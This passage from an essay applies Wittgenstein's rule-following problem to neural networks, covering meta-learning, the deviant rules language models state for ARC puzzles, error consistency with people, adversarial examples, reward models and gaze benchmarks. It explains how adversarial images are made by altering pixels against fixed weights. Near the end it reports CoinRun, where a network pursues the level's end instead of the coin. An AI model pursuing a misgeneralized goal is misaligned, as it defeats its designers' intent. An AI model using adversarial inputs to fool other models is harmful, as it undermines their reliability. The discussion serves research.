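In 2023 Lake and Baroni built a network that did this task much as people do. They used meta-learning, or learning to learn, which adds a second loop of training around the usual one. The toy model with two weights, w and v, can show how this works. It fitted 2, 4, 6, 8 perfectly and continued with 10 or 34, depending on whether v started at 0 or 1. Suppose v starts at 1, and the trainer gives the model a different series, 3, 6, 9, 12, and lets w settle at 3. The model then gives the fifth term as 15 + 24 = 39 instead of 15. The outer loop uses this error to change the *starting* value of v. After enough such series, v starts close to 0, and the model continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although those four numbers fit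 34 equally well.

The new bias comes from the fifth terms of the other series, which somebody had to supply. If the toy model had a third weight that multiplied (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5), neither loop would change it, because that product is zero for all five terms. Meta-learning moves the problem of the missing examples up a level, where it may be much smaller, but doesn't remove it.

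The 2023 network practised on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. Each prompt contained the study instructions and a new instruction. After this practice, the network could learn another language without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni had to build people's typical errors into the practice by hand so that the network would make them too. Lake and colleagues used real answers instead. They trained a network on the rules alone, then on the answers of 166 people who had learned eight other invented languages, and tested how well it predicted the answers of the original 23.

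The network that had seen people's answers did slightly better than the hand-made version. It gave each word its own symbol in 44 per cent of its errors, compared with 24 per cent of people's. Among errors that involved the reversing word, 7 per cent of the network's and 23 per cent of people's kept the original order. These figures aren't very close, but before the network had seen people's answers, its figures were 10 per cent and zero, and it made far fewer errors overall. Practice on the rules gave the network people's ability to combine them, but it acquired people's habits, roughly, from examples of those habits.

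Lake and colleagues used the same method on a task closer to Wittgenstein's lesson, in which people see a few numbers from an unknown rule and judge which other numbers belong. Given 66 and 78, an idealised reasoner with a list of about five thousand hypotheses assigns more than half of its probability to "multiples of 6". People largely miss that rule. Their judgments fit "even numbers" better, and also "numbers ending in 6", although 78 doesn't end in 6. Across 51 new sets of numbers, the reasoner's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who said yes. A network trained first to imitate the reasoner and then on people's judgments reached 0.81, while one trained only on people's judgments reached 0.54. In this case, then, the human examples were of little use to a learner that didn't already have a suitable bias.

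A bias like this may lie in a network's starting weights. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a transformer could quickly learn to alternate any two numbers, as in 5, 42, 5, 42. They then trained copies on different pairs and treated each copy's weights as a list of numbers. They added the list for 1 and 5 to the list for 2 and 6, then subtracted the list for 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated 1 and 6, which nobody had trained it to do. This worked much less reliably for networks that started from random weights or from ordinary training. The meta-learned starting weights evidently arrange what the network can learn next so that related rules have related weights. But the experimenters had decided in advance which rules the network would need.

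Language models get no such list of rules, but their training text contains many small patterns that begin with a few examples and then continue. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that learning to predict such text amounts to a form of meta-learning. They conclude that a network trained this way can have entirely different biases from one trained from scratch. If so, the small recurrent network that had trouble with the word "film" is a poor guide to what a large language model will do with three examples in a prompt. Griffiths and colleagues think models still differ from people, because misspellings or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour in ways that no rule would explain, though they add that people also follow rules imperfectly.

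### The rule behind a right answer

Researchers can ask a language model for its rule as well as its answer, just as the teacher can ask the pupil. They usually use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid is a transformation of the first. The solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

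In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from that year 480 simpler puzzles of this type, each about one concept such as "inside" or "above". They asked the models for the new grid and for the rule in words, and compared the results with answers people had given in 2023. OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent of the grids right, and people got 73 per cent.

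In one puzzle, the intended rule is to keep the middle colour in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and its stated rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occur least often. This happened to pick the middle colour in every example, and it also gave the right answer for the test. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number where sizes were equal, and remove the first two. This also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong grid for the test.

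These are fully deviant generalizations, since hardly any teacher would think of sorting colours by their code numbers. They were also fairly common. The models o3 and Gemini gave an unintended or wrong rule with about 27 per cent of their correct grids, Claude with 19 per cent, and people with 7 per cent. The human figure may be too low, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

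The comparison also isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures and the models saw digits. Someone looking at a 2 and a 1 might think of their order, but nobody would think that a red square comes before a blue one. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw digits. When the models received pictures, their scores dropped steeply, but, as with the 13-digit eggs, o3 stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid (40 per cent of the puzzles against 29 per cent).

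It is harder to establish whether a model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they checked. This suggests that Gemini's wrong grid came from the rule it stated, but it is weaker evidence about Claude's correct grid, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. The models' rules also varied between attempts. On 48 puzzles that each model tried three times, its rule fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. On many puzzles, a model may not be disposed to follow any single rule.

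Wrong answers reveal more about which rule was followed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with a short program that solves a given ARC puzzle and had a language model change a few lines until the program produced a particular wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they tried to model, which came from more than a thousand people and two recent open models. They could then run each altered program on the puzzle's examples to check whether the mistaken rule fitted them.

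People's wrong answers usually didn't fit all the examples. One puzzle asks the solver to colour the odd shape red and the others blue, and many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which is correct for the first two examples and wrong for the third. About 21 per cent of the human errors that the programs reproduced fitted some but not all of the examples, more often the early ones than the late ones. Only 1.7 per cent fitted all of them. People who went wrong had mostly overlooked evidence they had, so going back over the examples would have helped them, but it would not have helped the deviant pupil, whose rule already fits his examples.

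When GPT-OSS-120B had little time to reason, 3.0 per cent of its reproduced errors fitted every example. For the stronger Qwen3.5-27B the share was 6.7 per cent, but it made fewer errors overall. Each model gave 4,000 answers. If those shares hold for all the reproduced errors, about 47 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers and about 20 of Qwen3.5-27B's were wrong but fitted every example. A stronger model makes fewer careless mistakes, so cases where the examples allowed another rule make up a larger share of its errors.

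GPT-OSS-120B was much more accurate when it reasoned more, solving 25 per cent of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, 51 per cent at the middle one and 72 per cent at the highest. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81 per cent, and people solved about 60 per cent on a first attempt. LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now score close to the maximum on these puzzles.

Twenty answers in 4,000 is half of one per cent, but the researchers counted only the deviant rules they could find, and they searched close to the intended rule. Turning a program that removes the top and bottom objects into one that sorts shapes by the code numbers of their colours would probably take more than a few edited lines, so their search could miss it. The count also leaves out every case like Claude's middle colour, where the wrong rule gave the right grid.

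## Do people and networks that score alike also err alike?

Two pupils each get 90 sums out of 100 right. One goes wrong whenever a sum needs a carry, and the other misreads some of his own sevens as ones. To predict what either will write next, a teacher has to look at which sums they got wrong. Similarly, when a person and a network both label nine photographs in ten correctly, predicting their next labels requires looking at which photographs each got wrong. Many rules give the right label for an easy photograph, so mistakes are better evidence than correct answers of which rule a learner has.

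Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far two observers err on the same items, which they call error consistency. They used a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 86 per cent, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. In a test of 100 items, each makes ten errors and they share three of them, where chance would give one. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all ten and about −0.11 if they shared none.

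A high kappa doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different steps. A kappa of zero doesn't seem to prove that the strategies differ, though they hold that it does. Two pupils who both add the proper way but occasionally slip at random would have a kappa near zero.

Accuracy also limits kappa, although the formula corrects for chance. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time and a network that is right 50 per cent of the time can agree on at most 60 per cent of the items. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so their kappa can't be higher than 0.2, even if the network also misses every item that the person misses.

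### The first comparisons

The 2020 experiments compared people with sixteen convolutional networks. On the cue-conflict images, where the right answer was the shape, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored at least as high with people as ResNet-50 did. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

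Since these networks seldom chose the shape, some of the difference must come from accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that accuracy explains at least part of the low agreement in this early work. Accuracy can't easily explain all of it, because Geirhos and colleagues also found a large difference on ordinary photographs, which people and networks both labelled about 96 per cent correctly. However, that test had only two human observers and very few errors to compare.

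A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The more accurate networks also erred more like people on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and cue conflicts), but not on the other twelve, which included noise, low contrast and rotation. A network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not much like theirs. The errors of CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, were much more like people's.

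The networks mostly shared their errors with one another, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two networks of the same design trained on different pictures shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. If they are right, using one network to check another trained on the same pictures is less useful than it sounds, because both will tend to make the same errors.

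High accuracy also limits a network's kappa with people, whether or not the network has strange biases, because a network that makes few errors can't share many of theirs. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible kappa with people on these 17 sets is 0.67, which a network can reach only if its accuracy is 67 per cent. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, kappa has to approach zero. When they blurred the pictures for a version of CLIP, its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to the human average of 72 per cent, but its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37, not far below the 0.43 between people. A low kappa therefore doesn't always indicate a fault in the network.

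### Errors along a scale of difficulty

Averages over many distortions mix pictures that people find slightly harder with pictures nobody can recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the distortions by how much they harmed human accuracy. Their score for a distortion is

(average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures,

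where the logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), a conversion that stretches out differences near 100 per cent. On undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that cut everyone's accuracy to 70 per cent, a logit of 0.85, would score (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.6.

The scores fell into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as usual. Xu and colleagues call the next two "near" and "far", for moderate and severe difficulty. In the last, people were guessing, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. They tested 31 networks and measured both kappa and a stricter quantity, how often two observers who both get a picture wrong give it the *same* wrong label, again allowing for chance. They then divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with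 each other.

Vision-language models such as CLIP agreed most with people overall. With moderate distortions, convolutional networks did about as well, and vision transformers, which relate each patch of a picture to all the others, agreed least, although they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures. With severe distortions, vision transformers matched the vision-language models, while convolutional networks' agreement with people fell to almost nothing under heavy blur or noise. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

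The vision-language models may have succeeded because they learn from language or because they usually learn from far more pictures than the other models. CLIP also came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, but neither comparison separates the two causes.

Kappa measures whether observers err on the same pictures, while the stricter measure also considers whether they give the same wrong answer. At the harder contrast levels, people agreed closely on which pictures were difficult but hardly at all on what they mistook them for. With milder distortions, several people often mistook a picture for the same wrong object, and networks sometimes made the same mistake. Agreement on the wrong answer is more useful to a teacher, who could then predict that a pupil will write 1004 after 1000, rather than only that he will go wrong there.

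### Newer models and eighty silhouettes

Xu and colleagues' networks are all old by current standards. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had labelled for an earlier study. The newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The people were right 72 per cent of the time, and the average kappa between them was 0.49.

| Observer | Correct (%) | Kappa with people |
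|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 74 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 75 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83 | 0.32 |

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, but only four of those (Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5) erred as consistently with people as people do with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right label for 77.5 per cent of the silhouettes and people's most common label for 81.2 per cent, so on some silhouettes its wrong answer was also people's most common one. Its successors were about as accurate, but their errors were much less like people's.

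These results show that machines don't always err differently from people, but closely related models with similar accuracy differ too much to suggest steady convergence. Some of the differences may be noise, because with 80 silhouettes and about 20 errors per model, a few pictures can change kappa a lot. Among people, it ranged from 0.15 for one pair to 0.81 for another. Silhouettes are also one of the five kinds of picture on which networks had already begun to err like people in 2021. On a harder set of distortions, *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of vision models.

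### Changes that people don't notice

The pictures in these tests were hard for people too, but networks also make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. In a well-known example, adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda leads a network to label it "gibbon" with high confidence, while a person still sees a panda. Researchers call a picture made to mislead a network an adversarial example.

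To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, instead of adjusting them as in training, and changes the pixels to raise the score of a wrong label. Tiny changes can be enough because there are so many pixels. Suppose a unit multiplies the brightness of each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, by either 1 or −1 and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by one level in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 50,176. That is about as much as turning 197 black pixels white, which anyone would see.

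Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples, which many researchers had taken for a malfunction, arise because networks react to real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if its value tends to go with the right label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker can make within a set limit. Ordinary training favours whatever predicts the label, so a faint pattern that people can't see, which is useful but not robust, serves as well as a pair of ears if it predicts "cat" equally well.

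Their main experiment resembles a lesson from Wittgenstein. The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, chose a different label, say "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network labelled the picture "cat". They then added the altered picture to a new training set under that label. To a person, the new set looks like clear pictures with wrong labels. The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed scheme in the other, where all the dogs might become "cat" and all the cats "ship". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

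| Labels in the training set | Ten kinds of small picture, % correct | Subset of ImageNet, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| changed at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| changed by a fixed scheme | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the small pictures right. The fixed scheme is more remarkable because two rules fit its examples. A person who learned the words from these pictures would go by what they visibly show and call every ordinary dog a "cat". That rule would get none of the test pictures right. The network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have used the faint patterns in those cases, which still went with the usual labels. Although this generalization was deviant, it led to the answers we would normally want.

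The experiment also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures using one ResNet-50, and the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by that ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The networks seem to share reactions that people don't have.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built some that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the main result but puts such cases in a separate category, "adversarial bugs", which don't directly use any predictive feature of the data. So some of the odd reactions may be malfunctions.

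### Can people see what the network reacts to?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, doubted that human and machine reactions are so far apart. They mostly used "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as something such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They asked people to guess the network's label. With a choice of two labels, people picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. With 48 labels, 88 per cent of the participants did better than chance, and the result was similar when the question was simply "What is this?"

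Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the 88 per cent figure was misleading. Chance was one match in 48, so a participant counted as agreeing with the network after matching it on only two images. By this measure, even blindfolded participants would have shown 45 per cent agreement. The average participant matched the network on about 10 per cent of the images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half the images.

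They then ran their own experiments with images such as a bright orange curve that the network labels "volcano". When the alternatives were random labels, people chose the network's label for about half of the images. When the alternatives also fitted what was visible (a lighter, a missile or a table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The network had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99 per cent confidence.

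The reanalysis is convincing about the size of the effect. People can see that an orange curve is more like a volcano than a penguin, but it could still be many other objects. Both sides mainly used images with plainly visible colours and shapes, so their dispute has little bearing on the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures.

Other experiments used faint changes of that kind. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, cites 2018 work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, whose altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked at two copies of a photograph, each altered very slightly to push networks towards a different label. They asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed no cat. People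 chose the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, so the human visual system apparently responds to these patterns. But a slight lean in a forced choice is very different from calling a panda a gibbon, and no one in such an experiment would have used the words differently afterwards.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

Buckner connects the faint patterns to Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue". Like "green", the network's features carry over to new cases, though no human language has a word for them. Buckner asks whether these features are real properties of things that only an alien kind of perception can detect, or artefacts of how networks process pictures. Artefacts can also be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light near the edge of the frame, though it isn't an object in the scene.

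Ilyas and colleagues' results can't show whether the patterns come from the animals or from how the pictures were collected, because their test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. If the patterns come from the collection process, they might stop predicting anything when the cameras or file formats change, and a network that relied on them would fail for no reason a person could see. If they belong to the animals, the network is using evidence that we miss, and training it to ignore that evidence would make it more like us but somewhat worse at telling cats from dogs.

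### Different to us, the same to the network

An adversarial example looks unchanged to people but changes the network's response. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, pictures and sounds that seem very different to people but produce almost the same activity in a network. They called these model metamers, after metamers in colour science, which are physically different lights that look the same colour. To make one, they recorded the activity that a natural picture or sound produced at some layer of a network, then adjusted noise until its activity at that layer was almost the same.

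The network usually gave the metamer the same label as the original. People often couldn't recognise it at all, especially when the researchers had matched one of the later layers, and many of the metamers looked or sounded like noise. This was true of a wide range of networks, including some that did well on ordinary tests. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that each network had peculiarities of its own, in contrast to the errors and adversarial examples that networks share.

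Metamers show how much a network may treat as "the same" without anyone noticing. A teacher who tests a pupil only with ordinary pictures of cats will never discover that the pupil would also call a certain patch of noise a cat. But metamers are extremely unusual inputs that someone had to construct with full access to the network, so they are weak evidence of how often similar inputs would occur naturally.

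### Training networks to react as people do

One remedy is to train networks on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that the faint patterns stop being useful. Feather and colleagues found that this made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. The training also makes networks rely more on shape. But Geirhos and colleagues tested five such networks in 2021 and found that stronger adversarial training made them more vulnerable to other distortions, which widened another difference from people. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half.

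Neural networks tend to capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as that between animals and tools. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained networks on human judgments of similarity. People had seen three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers first adjusted one network to fit these choices, then used it to simulate many more, and trained other networks on the simulated choices.

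After the training, the networks agreed better with people on several kinds of similarity judgment, including some not used in the training, and their uncertainty was more like people's. They were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling pictures unlike those in their training. This is encouraging because it suggests that networks can be taught a human sense of similarity, and that it helps them in cases nobody has labelled. However, the simulated choices came from a network, so any mistake it made about human similarity could have passed to all the others.

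Agreement with people about similarity may not go together with agreement on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also gave their 45 models 500 odd-one-out problems with three objects each. Always picking the object in the same position would have matched people's usual choice 39 per cent of the time, and people's own choices matched on a retest 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made the most human-like errors on the silhouettes, matched people's usual choice 40 per cent of the time.

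## Does training on human language and feedback give a network our reactions?

Most of the networks compared with people so far learned from labelled pictures or short artificial lessons. A language model learns first from an enormous amount of human writing and then from people's judgments of its answers. If a network can pick up our reactions without growing up among us, this kind of training seems the most promising way.

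In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in a text. If the model gives 10 a probability of one quarter after "2, 4, 6, 8", and the text continues with 10, the error is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The error falls to 1 bit once the model gives 10 a probability of one half. Training on each word adjusts the model towards what somebody wrote next. Human text also contains much of what surrounds number series in life, such as teachers' corrections, arguments over whether a tomato is a fruit, and jokes about people who take instructions too literally. A pupil shown only four numbers has to guess how people go on after 8, but a language model has been trained on the continuation many times.

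In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train another network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers use several variants of this method.

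The procedure resembles Wittgenstein's lesson in §208, where the teacher guides the pupil by signs of agreement and rejection. But raters see only a small sample of the model's answers, and a reward model scores the rest. Like the pupil, the reward model learns from a finite set of examples of what people approve of. If raters usually preferred long answers because those happened to be more careful, "longer is better" would fit their choices as well as "more careful is better". Raters also correct only what they notice and care about. In his 1939 lectures on the foundations of mathematics, Wittgenstein imagined training a pupil on numbers below 100 and not minding what he did from 100 on, and said this would be a different mathematics. Raters may leave many such gaps in a model's training without meaning to.

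An optimist can reply that people also need training, company and correction to keep following rules in the same way, even in arithmetic, and that the psychological, social and cultural influences that keep them in agreement could guide the choice of training data for machines. This is sensible advice, since fewer rules fit a larger set of human examples. But Wittgenstein's teacher also relied on how the pupil reacted to training, and more training doesn't supply those reactions.

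### No body and no standing

One objection is that text leaves out much of what shapes our use of words. On Williams's view, a child learns "ball" by seeing and handling a ball while an adult looks at it too. On Cavell's, we apply "cruel" to new cases because we share feelings about cruelty. A language model has only the writing that results. It may apply "cruel" as we do where people have written enough about similar cases, but it may have little evidence to use where they haven't. So the objection is partly a prediction that models will do worst at things people do but never write down.

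Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, raises a different objection, which would remain even if engineers gave the model a body. When a person talks to a language model, only the person judges whether an answer is correct, only human beings are accountable for it, and the answer has no practical standing until somebody takes it up. If a station clerk gives a traveller the wrong time for the last train, the traveller can demand an explanation, and the clerk may lose the traveller's trust or even the job. If a chatbot gives the same wrong time, it may print an apology, but the railway company has to answer for the mistake. Fenoglio concludes that a model doesn't take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, however capable it becomes.

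For Fenoglio, this depends on the model's position among people, not on its behaviour. Whether future institutions could give a machine such a position remains open. No test result could count against the argument, so it offers an experimenter little help. It concerns whether a network follows the rule "+2" or only produces the right numbers, and gives no reason to expect the network to write 1004 after 1000. Accountability might still matter indirectly, because people who have to answer for their mistakes have a motive to look for them. A chatbot may correct itself when a user objects, but the conversation doesn't normally change its weights, so the next user may get the same mistake.

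### Would any good learner arrive at our concepts?

The objection about bodies depends on the assumption that a network would have to get our concepts from us. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners will converge on many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. The temperature of a gas, for example, sums up the motion of many molecules in one number, which is enough for most predictions about how the gas will affect its surroundings. If the hypothesis is right, a network could share our concept of temperature, or of a tree, without having a body like ours or living among us.

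*Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that learners need not converge on one set of abstractions, because words such as "success" mean different things in different activities, periods and cultures. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the essay in 2023 with suggestions from Chris Leong. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can pick out different natural abstractions in different contexts. This seems fair, since the two meanings of "bank" don't show that rivers are an arbitrary category. GPT-4's response quoted "Whereof one cannot speak, thereof one must be silent", a line from the *Tractatus*, whose account of language Wittgenstein later attacked.

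Another commenter raised a more serious doubt, which is that the usefulness of a summary depends on what the learner is trying to do. Because learners share one world and some aims, such as survival, this commenter expected a weak version of the hypothesis to hold, but added that we have too few learners free of human influence to test it. Language models can't serve as such learners. If a model trained on millions of pages about chairs has our concept of a chair, we can't tell whether any good learner would have it or whether the model has it because people wrote the pages. A third commenter expected the hypothesis to fail for moral values in particular.

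The best-known evidence of convergence comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that networks of different designs represent things more similarly as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They gave photographs to vision networks and the captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were close neighbours in both. The score is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, so two shared neighbours out of ten gives 0.2. The best pairs scored about 0.16, well above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Futrell and Mahowald cite this work as a sign that different designs can arrive at similar representations, which may then suggest hypotheses about the brain. They also accept that language models' representations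 don't always generalize as people's seem to.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Across six tasks, the larger models matched the children more closely in which tasks were hard for them. Within a task, though, questions that were easy for children were only slightly more likely to be easy for models. Children did relatively better at addition, and models at fractions. In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about other people's beliefs, the larger models' answers resembled those of abler children, while the smallest models' answers resembled those of less able ones. But every model performed close to chance at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. Children may learn this partly by turning objects in their hands, although the way the models process images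 could also explain the failure.

Even complete convergence between a network's concepts and ours would not show that it generalizes as we do. The deviant pupil and his teacher both have the concepts of adding 2 and adding 4, but they differ over what the lesson was about.

### Following a finger

Wittgenstein's example of the pointing hand is a good test of what a model can learn from text and captioned pictures, because hardly anyone writes down that we follow a pointing hand from wrist to fingertip. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models with pictures from the viewpoint of someone pointing at an object, and asked questions such as what "this" is or whether it is edible. Some pictures came from a simulator and others from eight volunteers wearing camera glasses. The table gives average scores in per cent.

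| | Simulated pictures | Real pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Random choice | 31.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 71.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on simulated pointing | 81.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |

A model could guess some of the answers from the scene, so a score of 62 doesn't mean that it followed the finger 62 per cent of the time. The wrong answers are more informative. Li and colleagues examined 400 of them from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most often, the model had either picked the object right beside the finger or ignored the gesture and picked something conspicuous. In one picture, the user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one. Both models got it wrong, apparently because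 they treated the finger as marking a spot in the picture and not a direction in the room. Their mistake differs from that of the person in §185, who looks from finger-tip to wrist.

Fine-tuning on simulated hands improved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about real ones by 14 percentage points. Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, had similar success with video. The best existing model scored 62.7 per cent on their questions, and a model that also received the positions of the hand's joints scored 68.1 per cent after training. They blame the existing models' weaker results on a shortage of gestures in the usual training data and on model designs that don't represent hands explicitly.

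Models also have trouble telling where someone is looking. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects, and asked people and models which object it was. In a pilot study, 59 people answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly, while 94 of 111 models did no better than guessing. With four objects, people were right 76 per cent of the time. On photographs of roughly equal difficulty, GPT-5.2 was right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

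In other photographs, the person's head faced one object while the eyes looked at another. GPT-5.2 chose the object in front of the face more often than the one the person was looking at. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, because people in internet photographs may seldom face one way and look another. When they fine-tuned a specialised gaze network on their own photographs, its accuracy when the head and eyes pointed at different objects rose from 16 to 34 per cent.

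Newer models do better on other pictures. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate the point a person in a photograph was looking at. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction wrong by 16.4 degrees on average and GPT-5.4 by 22.4. The best specialised network, which is about as accurate as a person, was off by 11. But in many of these photographs, the direction of the head may be enough to find the point. Zhang and colleagues point out that two specialised systems match people on this collection, but both did much worse than people on Zhang's pictures. Models came closer to the specialised networks when Wang and colleagues asked whether two people were looking at each other, perhaps because the answer is often clear from the situation.

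How accurately models located a gaze depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B's error was 48.5 degrees with a plain question and 30.7 degrees when the prompt included two worked examples that reasoned step by step about the scene, the head and the eyes. People follow a gaze as a natural reaction, but this model needed something like an interpretation to reach even that accuracy.

### The coin at the end of the level

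A network may also learn the wrong goal from its training. In a well-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the network for reaching the coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the network still steered the character skilfully past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

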